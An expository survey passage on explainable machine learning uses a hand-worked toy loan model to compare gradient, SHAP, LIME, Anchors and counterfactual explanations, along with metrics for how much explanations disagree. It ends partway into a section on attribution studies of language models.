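# Disagreement among post-hoc explanation methods, and why counterfactual explanations differ

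## Post-hoc explanations, and one loan refusal explained several ways

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after training and without changing the model. People want these explanations because many models are black boxes, which means people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between, usually because the model is too large. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. Even that network has 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and larger networks have millions.

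The methods described here give local explanations, which explain one output for one input, such as a patient's diagnosis or an applicant's loan decision. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, describe the usual setting, in which the model is already trained, its parameters are fixed, and the question concerns a single case. Most explanations take one of two forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's score. A counterfactual explanation is a statement that changing certain inputs to certain values would have changed the model's decision.

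Practitioners see different methods give different explanations of the same output every day. When feature attributions differ, many people take this as a sign that some of them are wrong. Counterfactual explanations have a better reputation, and some argue that they cannot be wrong in the way an attribution can. Whether this is true depends a good deal on how each method works.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

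Suppose a lender's model takes three features: an applicant's income and savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and the number of years the applicant has spent in the current job. It computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + 3 \times \text{savings} + 1 \times \text{years in job}.$$

The score is the number the model outputs. The decision depends on a threshold, here 20: the lender approves the loan if the score is 20 or more and refuses it otherwise.

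The applicant earns £40,000, has £10,000 in savings and has been in the job for six years. Written as (income, savings, years), this is (4, 1, 6), which scores 8 + 3 + 6 = 17, and the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant is (5, 1, 2) and scores 10 + 3 + 2 = 15, so this applicant is two points above average but three points short of approval.

A formula this short can be understood without an explanation method, and a real credit model would be far more complicated. But because we know exactly how this toy model works, any differences among the explanations must come from the methods used to produce them.

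### Attributions from gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay put:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the function that computes the score, $x$ is the input and $x_i$ is its $i$-th feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers, reasoning from the linear case. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately a linear function whose weights are the gradient. A pixel with a large gradient therefore needs only a small change to move the score a lot. The loan score is linear everywhere, so its gradient is just the coefficients, (2, 3, 1), and savings rank first. Every applicant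 gets this same attribution. It also depends on the units. With money in thousands of pounds, the coefficients become 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and years in the job rank first.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value the feature actually has:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The practice is older than deep learning. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people who debug linear models regularly look at coefficients multiplied by feature values. For the loan, the products are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 6 = 6, so the attribution is (8, 3, 6) and income ranks first. The three numbers add up to the score of 17. This attribution implicitly compares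 the applicant with an imaginary one who has no income, no savings and no time in the job. The reference input, or set of inputs, against which an attribution measures a feature's contribution is called its baseline.

Both methods look at the gradient only at the input itself, which causes trouble where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for the output, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

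$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature receives an attribution of 1, the full rise in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness.

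The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks, but a loan has no equally obvious baseline. The gradient of the loan score is constant along the line from the baseline to the applicant, so Integrated Gradients gives each feature its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. A baseline of zero gives (8, 3, 6) again, and the average applicant as baseline gives (−2, 0, +4). Part of the method's appeal was the claim that only it satisfies certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new results that uniquely identify the method within a class of attribution methods.

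### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work on any classifier, which is what "model-agnostic" means, so LIME uses nothing except the model's outputs. It makes many variants of the input by switching parts of it off, such as words in a text or patches in a picture, and runs the model on each. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case in question. The surrogate is usually linear, and its weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

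$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates. The term $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared gaps between the model's output and the surrogate's over all the variants, and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants close to the original. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words with a nonzero weight.

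The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. The LIME explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not. It gave weight to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class.

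For the loan, the surrogate's weights depend on what value a feature takes when it is switched off. A surrogate with a constant term and all three features can copy a linear score exactly, so its weights are (8, 3, 6) if "off" means zero and (−2, 0, +4) if "off" means the average applicant's value.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the score as the payoff. With nothing known about the applicant, the best guess is the average score. Revealing the features one at a time moves that guess, and a feature's Shapley value is the amount by which it moves the guess, averaged over every order in which one could reveal them:

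$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is a subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For the loan, the calculation starts from the average applicant's score of 15 and assumes, for simplicity, that the features are independent. Revealing that income is 4, where the average is 5, lowers the expected score to 13. Savings are average, so they leave it at 13. Six years in the job, where the average is two, raise it to 17. In a linear model each step has the same size whatever the order, so averaging over orders changes nothing. The Shapley values are therefore (−2, 0, +4), and years in the job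 rank first. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models, which is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's difference from its mean.

The case for these particular numbers is a theorem. Once it is settled what an absent feature means, Lundberg and Lee show, only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- Local accuracy: the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's score.
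- Missingness: an absent feature receives nothing.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all of this. Lundberg and Lee derive the weighting of variants that makes a LIME-style regression return Shapley values, a method called Kernel SHAP. Some shortcut of this kind is necessary in practice because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

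On the loan, Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree as long as both start from the average applicant, but they can differ in other cases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

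### Anchors: a rule in place of numbers

A user who has a LIME explanation in hand does not know how far it reaches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, raised this problem with their own method: the linear weights may be right near one case, but nothing marks where "near" ends. Their answer was Anchors, which produces an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that nearly always fixes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. For one person in a census dataset, whom a model placed in the group earning no more than 50,000 dollars, the anchor was that the person had no education beyond high school. The quality of a rule $c$ is its precision,

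$$\text{Precision}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid c, x)} \big[ \mathbb{1}_{f(z) = f(x)} \big]$$

which is the share of inputs $z$ meeting the rule for which the model gives the same output as for $x$. In this formula $f$ stands for the predicted class, such as "refuse", and not for a score.

A rule can reach perfect precision by being so specific that only the original case satisfies it, which makes it useless. The first version of the method therefore looks for the shortest rule with a precision of, say, 95%. *MAnchors* (2025) sets out a later formulation, which looks among the sufficiently precise rules for the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest part of the input space. A user study in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) found that people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort,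 than people given linear explanations or none.

A plausible anchor for the loan refusal is "income at most 4 and savings at most 1". Anyone who fits that description gets at most 11 points from income and savings, and so needs at least nine years in the job to reach 20. If 95 in 100 such people have been in their jobs for less than nine years, the anchor has a precision of at least 95%. An anchor gives conditions that are enough to keep the decision as it is, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would overturn it.

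### Counterfactual explanations and the search for them

Explanations that identify a change that would reverse a classification were first developed for text. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, studied document classifiers, whose inputs can include millions of variables, one for each word. A list of weights for that many words does not help a manager. If a model labels a website as adult content, their explanation is a set of words whose removal would change the label. A journal article, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, followed in 2014. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, date the counterfactual explanation of predictions from this work. Martens is describing his own contribution there, but the account by Wachter and colleagues broadly agrees. They cite Martens and Provost as the only earlier machine-learning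 work to share their interest in altering a classifier's outcome, but object that the method can only remove words and does not extend easily to adding words or to continuous quantities such as income.

Wachter and colleagues came to the subject from law. European lawyers were arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and companies had reasons to keep their models secret. Wachter and colleagues proposed that a person can understand a decision, contest it or work out how to get a better one next time without knowing the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

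In their general definition, a counterfactual explanation has two parts: the model returned a score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned a different score $p'$ if those variables had had certain other values, with everything else unchanged. The definition is about scores, but it also covers the loan decision, because any score of 20 or more brings approval. A changed input is a valid counterfactual if the model returns the other decision for it. Ideally the change is also small, so that the explanation describes the nearest case with the other outcome.

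To find such an input, Wachter and colleagues turn the training procedure around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights $w$. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \big( f_w(x') - y' \big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x'$ is the candidate input and $y'$ is the target, which for the loan is a score of 20. (In Integrated Gradients, $x'$ stood for the baseline.) The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and in practice the search raises it step by step until the model's output is close enough to the target.

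That leaves the distance $d$, which matters more than the choice of search algorithm. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice,

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that alter few features. The loan shows why. If all three deviations equal 1, the cheapest way to gain three points is to raise savings by one unit and leave the rest alone. With squared differences in place of absolute ones, the nearest input that reaches 20 is roughly (4.43, 1.64, 6.21), a small adjustment to everything, which is valid but hard to put into a sentence.

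Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the different solutions it finds. They expect that a varied set will often serve a person better than the single nearest case.

### Six explanations of one refusal

Our applicant is three points short. If only one feature changes, the required change is three divided by that feature's coefficient, which gives three counterfactuals:

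- With an income of 5.5 (£55,000), the score would be 11 + 3 + 6 = 20.
- With savings of 2 (£20,000), it would be 8 + 6 + 6 = 20.
- With nine years in the job, it would be 8 + 3 + 9 = 20.

All three are valid because in each case the score equals the threshold and the lender approves. The table shows them alongside the three attributions.

| Explanation | Income | Savings | Years in job | Feature it puts first |
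|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 3 | 1 | Savings |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 3 | 6 | Income |
| Shapley values, against the average applicant | −2 | 0 | +4 | Years in job |
| Counterfactual on income | 4 → 5.5 | 1 | 6 | Income |
| Counterfactual on savings | 4 | 1 → 2 | 6 | Savings |
| Counterfactual on years | 4 | 1 | 6 → 9 | Years in job |

An applicant who received all six explanations could reasonably be confused. The Shapley value of savings is zero, yet another £10,000 of savings would have secured the loan. Years in the job has the largest Shapley value, even though it counts in the applicant's favour and the loan was refused.

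The two families look equally divided, since the three attributions each put a different feature first, and so do the three counterfactuals. Shmueli and colleagues point out that methods such as LIME and SHAP explain a numerical score, while counterfactuals explain the predicted class. But in the loan example the score and the decision come from one formula and one threshold, and the arithmetic in all six rows is correct, so this difference doesn't yet explain why anyone would say that only the attributions can contain errors.

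## What counts as disagreement and how it is measured

Two explanations of the same refusal can differ in many ways, but only some of these differences bother the people who use explanations at work. To learn which ones do, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The interviewees worked at three American companies in technology and finance, and all used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into some form of disagreement.

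Krishna and colleagues recruited through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so the 84% figure applies to regular users of these methods, not to data scientists in general. In their later online study, 14 of 19 respondents (74%) said they encountered disagreement in their daily work. This is only a partial check on the first result, because about half of the respondents had also been interviewed for the first study.

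### What practitioners mean by disagreement

The interviewees named four things that would make them say two explanations disagree:

- The top features differ (84%). Most people look only at the five or ten features with the largest attributions, and one explanation may list features that the other leaves out.
- The top features come in a different order (72%).
- The signs differ (76%). One participant had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial, and another in which it counted against the denial.
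- Particular features of interest swap places (64%). Someone who always checks whether salary matters more than credit score will notice if two methods give opposite answers, wherever the two features stand in the full list.

Twenty-four of the 25 interviewees (96%) thought that raw attribution values from different methods are not directly comparable. In the loan example from the previous section, the gradient for savings is 3, which means three points for each additional £10,000. The Shapley value for savings is 0, which means that this applicant's savings add no points compared with the average applicant's. The first is a rate and the second is an amount, so they have different units and subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The interviewees still expected the methods to agree on which features matter most and in what order, and complained that they often did not.

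### Six measures for attributions

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them rank features by the absolute value of their attributions and compare only the top $k$, where the user picks $k$. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of top-$k$ features in explanations $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(j)$ and $s_a(j)$ be feature $j$'s rank and the sign of its attribution in explanation $a$.

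Feature agreement is the share of the top features that the two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists:

$$\text{RankAgreement} = \frac{|\{j \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(j) = r_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both:

$$\text{SignAgreement} = \frac{|\{j \in T_a \cap T_b : s_a(j) = s_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

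Signed rank agreement requires both at once, which makes it the strictest of the four:

$$\text{SignedRankAgreement} = \frac{|\{j \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(j) = r_b(j),\; s_a(j) = s_b(j)\}|}{k}$$

The remaining two measures work on any set of $n$ features that the user cares about. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it is

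$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j \big( r_a(j) - r_b(j) \big)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order:

$$\text{PairwiseRankAgreement} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[ o_a(i,j) = o_b(i,j) \big]$$

Here $o_a(i,j)$ is 1 if explanation $a$ ranks feature $i$ above feature $j$, and 0 otherwise. For all six measures, a lower value means stronger disagreement.

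In the loan example, the gradient is (2, 3, 1) for income, savings and years in the job, so savings rank first, income second and years third. The Shapley values are (−2, 0, +4), and ranking them by absolute value gives the reverse order, with years first, income second and savings third. Income has the same rank in both, while savings and years each move two places, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/24 = −1. No pair of features keeps its order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.

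Gradient times input gives (8, 3, 6), which is closer to the Shapley values. Savings come last in both, and income and years swap places. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/24 = 0.5, and two of the three pairs of features keep their order. With $k = 2$, the top two features are income and years in both explanations, so feature agreement is 1. Years in the job has a positive sign in both, but income gets +8 from gradient times input and −2 from the Shapley values, so sign agreement is 1/2. Neither feature holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.

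| Measure | Gradient and Shapley | Gradient times input and Shapley | Gradient and gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the table, the gradient and the Shapley values have the lowest possible rank correlation, but they also have the highest rank agreement of the three pairs because both rank income second. Reporting only one measure can therefore make the same pair look very bad or comparatively good.

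Cut-offs add a further choice. Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the score is below 0.75, or below 0.5 in the case of rank correlation. By this rule gradient times input and the Shapley values disagree non-trivially on pairwise rank agreement (2/3) but not on rank correlation (exactly 0.5), although both scores come from the same two rankings. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit to features that are only a few places apart:

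$$\text{WeightedRankAgreement} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in T_a \cap T_b} \left( 1 - \frac{|r_a(j) - r_b(j)|}{k} \right)$$

At $k = 2$, gradient times input and the Shapley values rank each feature one place apart, so the score rises from 0 to 1/2.

Ranks are also less neutral than the interviewees assumed, because they can depend on the units of measurement. As the previous section showed, recording money in thousands of pounds moves years in the job to the top of the gradient's ranking but leaves the Shapley values unchanged. The rank correlation between the two explanations rises from −1 to 0.5, although the lender would make the same decisions. The interviewees were right not to compare the raw numbers, but ranking them does not remove the problem, because the ranks are computed from those numbers.

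### What the scores leave open

Feature agreement is always 1 when $k$ equals the total number of features, since both lists then contain every feature. Smaller values of $k$ also inflate it, though less. With seven features and $k = 5$, any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 5/7, or about 0.71. Krishna and colleagues used this setting for one of their main datasets, on the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. A feature agreement of 0.75 on that dataset is hardly better than chance.

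A larger limitation is that none of the six scores shows which explanation is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning against trusting a single explanation without further checks, and adds that explanations in close agreement can all be wrong. In the loan example, SHAP and a version of LIME that replaces a switched-off feature with its average value agree perfectly on (−2, 0, +4). But an applicant who concluded that savings make no difference would be mistaken, as the counterfactual on savings shows. The gradient and the Shapley values have the worst possible rank correlation, even though both are calculated correctly.

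The measures can test correctness if we already know that one of the two explanations is right. In *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) use them to compare a method's output with a ground-truth explanation, for instance the coefficients of a logistic regression. They also warn that the ground truth has to be about the model and not just about the data. Suppose the labels in a dataset depend on features A and B, and features C and D are correlated with them. A model may rely on C and D and still predict accurately. An explanation that picks out C and D is then correct, but a comparison with A and B would mark it as a failure.

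Even for a fully transparent model, someone has to choose which numbers count as the ground truth. If we use the loan model's coefficients, (2, 3, 1), as the ground truth, the gradient scores perfectly and the Shapley values get a rank correlation of −1. If we use contributions relative to the average applicant, the scores are reversed.

Researchers have proposed many criteria for evaluating explanations directly against the model's behaviour, but these criteria conflict as well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they put the same two explanations in opposite orders. It proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, three established criteria, are rank-non-equivalent in every pairing. Infidelity is the average squared error when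 we use an attribution to predict how the model's score will respond to changes in the input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to explanations that pick out a set of important features. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only those features remain, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when we delete those features, and a larger drop is better.

A second toy lender shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. This lender gives six points for having a guarantor or owning a house (having both adds nothing) and four points for a clean payment record. An applicant who has all three gets 10 points. One explanation picks out the guarantor, and another the payment record.

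- With the guarantor alone the score is 6, a drop of four points. With the record alone it is 4, a drop of six. Sufficiency favours the guarantor.
- Without the guarantor the score is still 10, because of the house. Without the record it falls to 6. Comprehensiveness favours the record.

Neither criterion contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreement over what a concept means, disagreement over how to make it precise, and error in measuring something already precise. They attribute conflicts like this one to the choices made in turning a loose requirement into a precise one. Disagreements among the explanations themselves seem to arise in much the same way.

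### Measures for counterfactuals

Most of the six measures do not apply to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual that changes only savings leaves the other two features as they were. It does not rank the features or give each a signed weight, so rank and sign measures cannot be computed. There is also no fixed $k$, because one counterfactual may change a single feature and another may change six. Counterfactuals can still be compared by the set of features each one changes, written here as $E_a$ for counterfactual $a$.

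Feature disagreement is the share of the features changed in one counterfactual that the other leaves alone:

$$\text{FeatureDisagreement}(a, b) = \frac{|E_a \setminus E_b|}{|E_a|}$$

Feature disagreement depends on which of the two counterfactuals it is measured from. The previous section mentioned a counterfactual that reaches the threshold through small changes to all three features. Measured from the counterfactual that changes only savings, the disagreement is 0, because the three-feature counterfactual changes savings too. Measured in the other direction, it is 2/3, because the savings counterfactual leaves income and years unchanged.

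Two more measures describe a whole collection of counterfactuals for the same decision. With $F$ as the set of all features, relative feature span is the share of features that appear in at least one of the counterfactuals, and relative feature exclusion is the share that are absent from at least one:

$$\text{Span} = \frac{|E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_m|}{|F|} \qquad \text{Exclusion} = \frac{|(F \setminus E_1) \cup \dots \cup (F \setminus E_m)|}{|F|}$$

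These measures address the practical worry that whoever supplies the explanation may choose among several. If span is high, a lender can probably find a counterfactual that includes a particular feature it wants to mention, and if exclusion is high, it can probably find one that omits a feature it would prefer not to mention.

The three loan counterfactuals change income only, savings only and years only. No two share a feature, so feature disagreement is 100% for every pair. Each feature appears in at least one counterfactual, so the span is 100%, and each is missing from at least one, so the exclusion is also 100%. The lender could attribute the refusal to any one of the features and not mention the others.

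Exclusion reaches 100% whenever no feature appears in every counterfactual, so two counterfactuals that share no features are enough. Span is harder to raise, especially if each counterfactual changes only a few features. All three measures ignore the size of the changes. A counterfactual that raises savings to £20,000 and one that raises them to £90,000 have a feature disagreement of 0, though an applicant would care a lot about which one the lender sent.

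### When a disagreement is a contradiction

The participant who had seen bankruptcy with opposite signs in two explanations thought the prediction deserved trust under one but not the other. This assumes that at most one of the explanations can be right, which a mismatch in signs does not establish.

Here, a difference is any way in which two explanations are not identical, including their format. A disagreement is a measured difference between two explanations of the same output, whether or not both can be true. A contradiction is a disagreement in which the explanations cannot both be true.

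To check for a contradiction, we can write out each explanation as a full sentence. For income, gradient times input becomes "compared with having no income, this applicant's income adds eight points to the score". The Shapley value becomes "compared with the average applicant's income, this applicant's income takes two points off the score". Both sentences are true. If we drop the baseline from each, we are left with "income raised the score" and "income lowered the score", which contradict each other. Koenen and Wright argue that this is common because changing the baseline changes the question, and a feature that is relevant against one baseline can be irrelevant against another. Here, savings contribute three points against a baseline of zero and none against the average.

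The three loan counterfactuals disagree completely by the measures above, but they do not contradict one another, because each describes a different imaginary applicant and the lender would approve all three.

Two explanations can contradict each other without any of the six measures detecting it. Suppose two programs calculate Shapley values for the same applicant, with the same model and the same average applicant as baseline, and one returns (−2, 0, +4) while the other returns (−2, 0, +3). The second set must be wrong, because it doesn't add up to the two points that separate the applicant from the average. But both sets have the same signs and rank the features in the same order, so all six measures give a perfect score. Since two true explanations can also show high disagreement, the measures don't establish whether explanations contradict each other.

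Explanations of different kinds can also contradict each other. The anchor in the previous section (income at most 4, savings at most 1) had a precision of at least 95%. The counterfactual on years describes someone who meets that rule but gets the loan after nine years in the job. The two don't conflict, because the rule allows exceptions. If someone claimed that the anchor had 100% precision over every possible length of employment, the counterfactual would prove the claim false, and anyone could confirm this by running the model on (4, 1, 9).

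### Stricter definitions

If so much disagreement comes from methods that measure different things, one response is to count only disagreements between methods that share certain choices. Two proposals from 2026 do this, but they hold different choices fixed.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds a feature-based explanation from three operations. Masking replaces an absent feature with a single baseline value, values drawn from the data regardless of the other features (marginal masking), or values that typically go with the features still present (conditional masking). Behaviour is the quantity to explain, such as one prediction or the model's accuracy over a dataset. The interaction rule determines how much credit a feature gets for effects it produces jointly with others: none (a "pure" effect), all of it ("full"), or a share, as with Shapley values ("partial").

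Local and global explanations describe different things, as do explanations of single features and explanations of groups of features. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only explanations of the same behaviour and type of influence. Two such explanations disagree if and only if they differ because of the choice of masking or interaction rule.

Their toy model is

$$f(X) = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

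where $X_1$ averages zero, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. Take a case with $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 1$, and use marginal masking. If we know only $X_1$, the product $3X_1X_2$ is equally likely to be 6 or −6, so the pure effect of $X_1$ is 0. If we know everything else and then add $X_1$, the product goes from an average of 0 to 6, so the full effect is 6. The Shapley value divides the 6 equally between the two features and gives $X_1$ a 3. All three figures are correct. Among cases where $X_2$ is always 1, the product is simply $3X_1$ and every rule gives 6. *GRANITE* is a method for finding such regions automatically. On data about bicycle hire, three levels of splitting left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the type of explanation.

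With the behaviour fixed, both explanations are in the same units, so Herbinger and colleagues can do what 24 of the 25 data scientists would not, and compare raw values. Their measure averages the following sum over the cases in a region:

$$\sum_i \ell\big( \phi_1(i) - \phi_2(i) \big)$$

Here $\phi_1(i)$ and $\phi_2(i)$ are the two attributions for feature $i$, and $\ell$ may be the absolute value or the square. For our one applicant, gradient times input is equivalent to Shapley values with a baseline of zero. It differs from Shapley values against the average applicant by 10 for income, 3 for savings and 2 for years, which add up to 15. These gaps are the points the average applicant earns from each feature, so the disagreement comes entirely from the difference between the two baselines.

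Sarpong and Commey argue for a stricter condition, that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. The value function is the expected score when only some features are known, so it covers what *GRANITE* calls masking. The path is the route from baseline to input in a method such as Integrated Gradients, and the perturbation distribution is the set of altered inputs that a method such as LIME tries. If these choices differ, the disagreement reflects them and not the model. Sarpong and Commey note that commonly reported disagreements, such as that between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, fail this condition, and that agreement between such methods would be more surprising.

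Sarpong and Commey recommend three checks before reporting a substantive disagreement. The first is whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, the second is whether they use the same value function and baseline, and the third is how much of the gap is approximation error. The gradient and the Shapley values for the loan pass the first check but fail the second, so their rank correlation of −1 would not count as a substantive disagreement. The two programs that returned +4 and +3 for years in the job pass both, and the third check would presumably reveal a faulty or badly approximated calculation.

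Herbinger and colleagues count a difference in masking as one of the two things that make a disagreement, while Sarpong and Commey treat it as a reason to set the disagreement aside. Judging by the toy model, Sarpong and Commey's stricter condition goes a little too far. The pure effect of $X_4$ is $2x_4$ under marginal masking. Under conditional masking it is $2x_4$ plus the average value of $X_3$ given $X_4$, because $X_4$ is informative about $X_3$. This extra term would disappear if the model did not use $X_3$, so we can learn something about the model from the gap, provided we know exactly how the two calculations differ.

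Many practitioners do not know that and use a much looser notion of disagreement. Schlegel and Hänsch include differences that come from the settings of a single method. They studied models that detect floods in satellite radar images, where an explanation is a heat map made by altering patches of the image and recording how the output changes. Different patch sizes, patch shapes and replacement values gave different maps, some apparently contradictory. None of these comparisons would meet Sarpong and Commey's condition, because the perturbations differ. But an analyst who has seen only one map would want to know that another reasonable setting highlights a different part of the image. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model, not as a weakness.

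The looser notion helps anyone deciding whether to rely on an explanation, because it shows when the choice of method matters and requires no knowledge of how the methods work. The strict conditions are better for finding errors, because they keep a developer from looking for a fault in the model when only the baseline changed. They are less useful to a loan applicant, who will rarely learn which baseline the lender used.

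## How often feature attributions disagree, and why

The first systematic measurements of disagreement came from a debate about language models. Many of these models have an attention mechanism, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight that controls how much it contributes to later calculations. Researchers had been using these weights as explanations. In 2019 Jain and Wallace objected that the weights correlated poorly with attributions computed from gradients or by leaving words out. Several later papers then treated a higher correlation with established attribution methods as a sign of a better explanation. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked in *Order in the Court* whether the established methods correlate with one another.

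Neely and colleagues compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on 500 test cases from each of five datasets. DeepLIFT passes contributions, measured relative to a baseline, backwards through a network layer by layer. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are fast approximations of Shapley values, built on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. The models were a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the design behind current large language models). Two datasets had single texts to classify as positive or negative, and three had pairs of texts, for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts the other.

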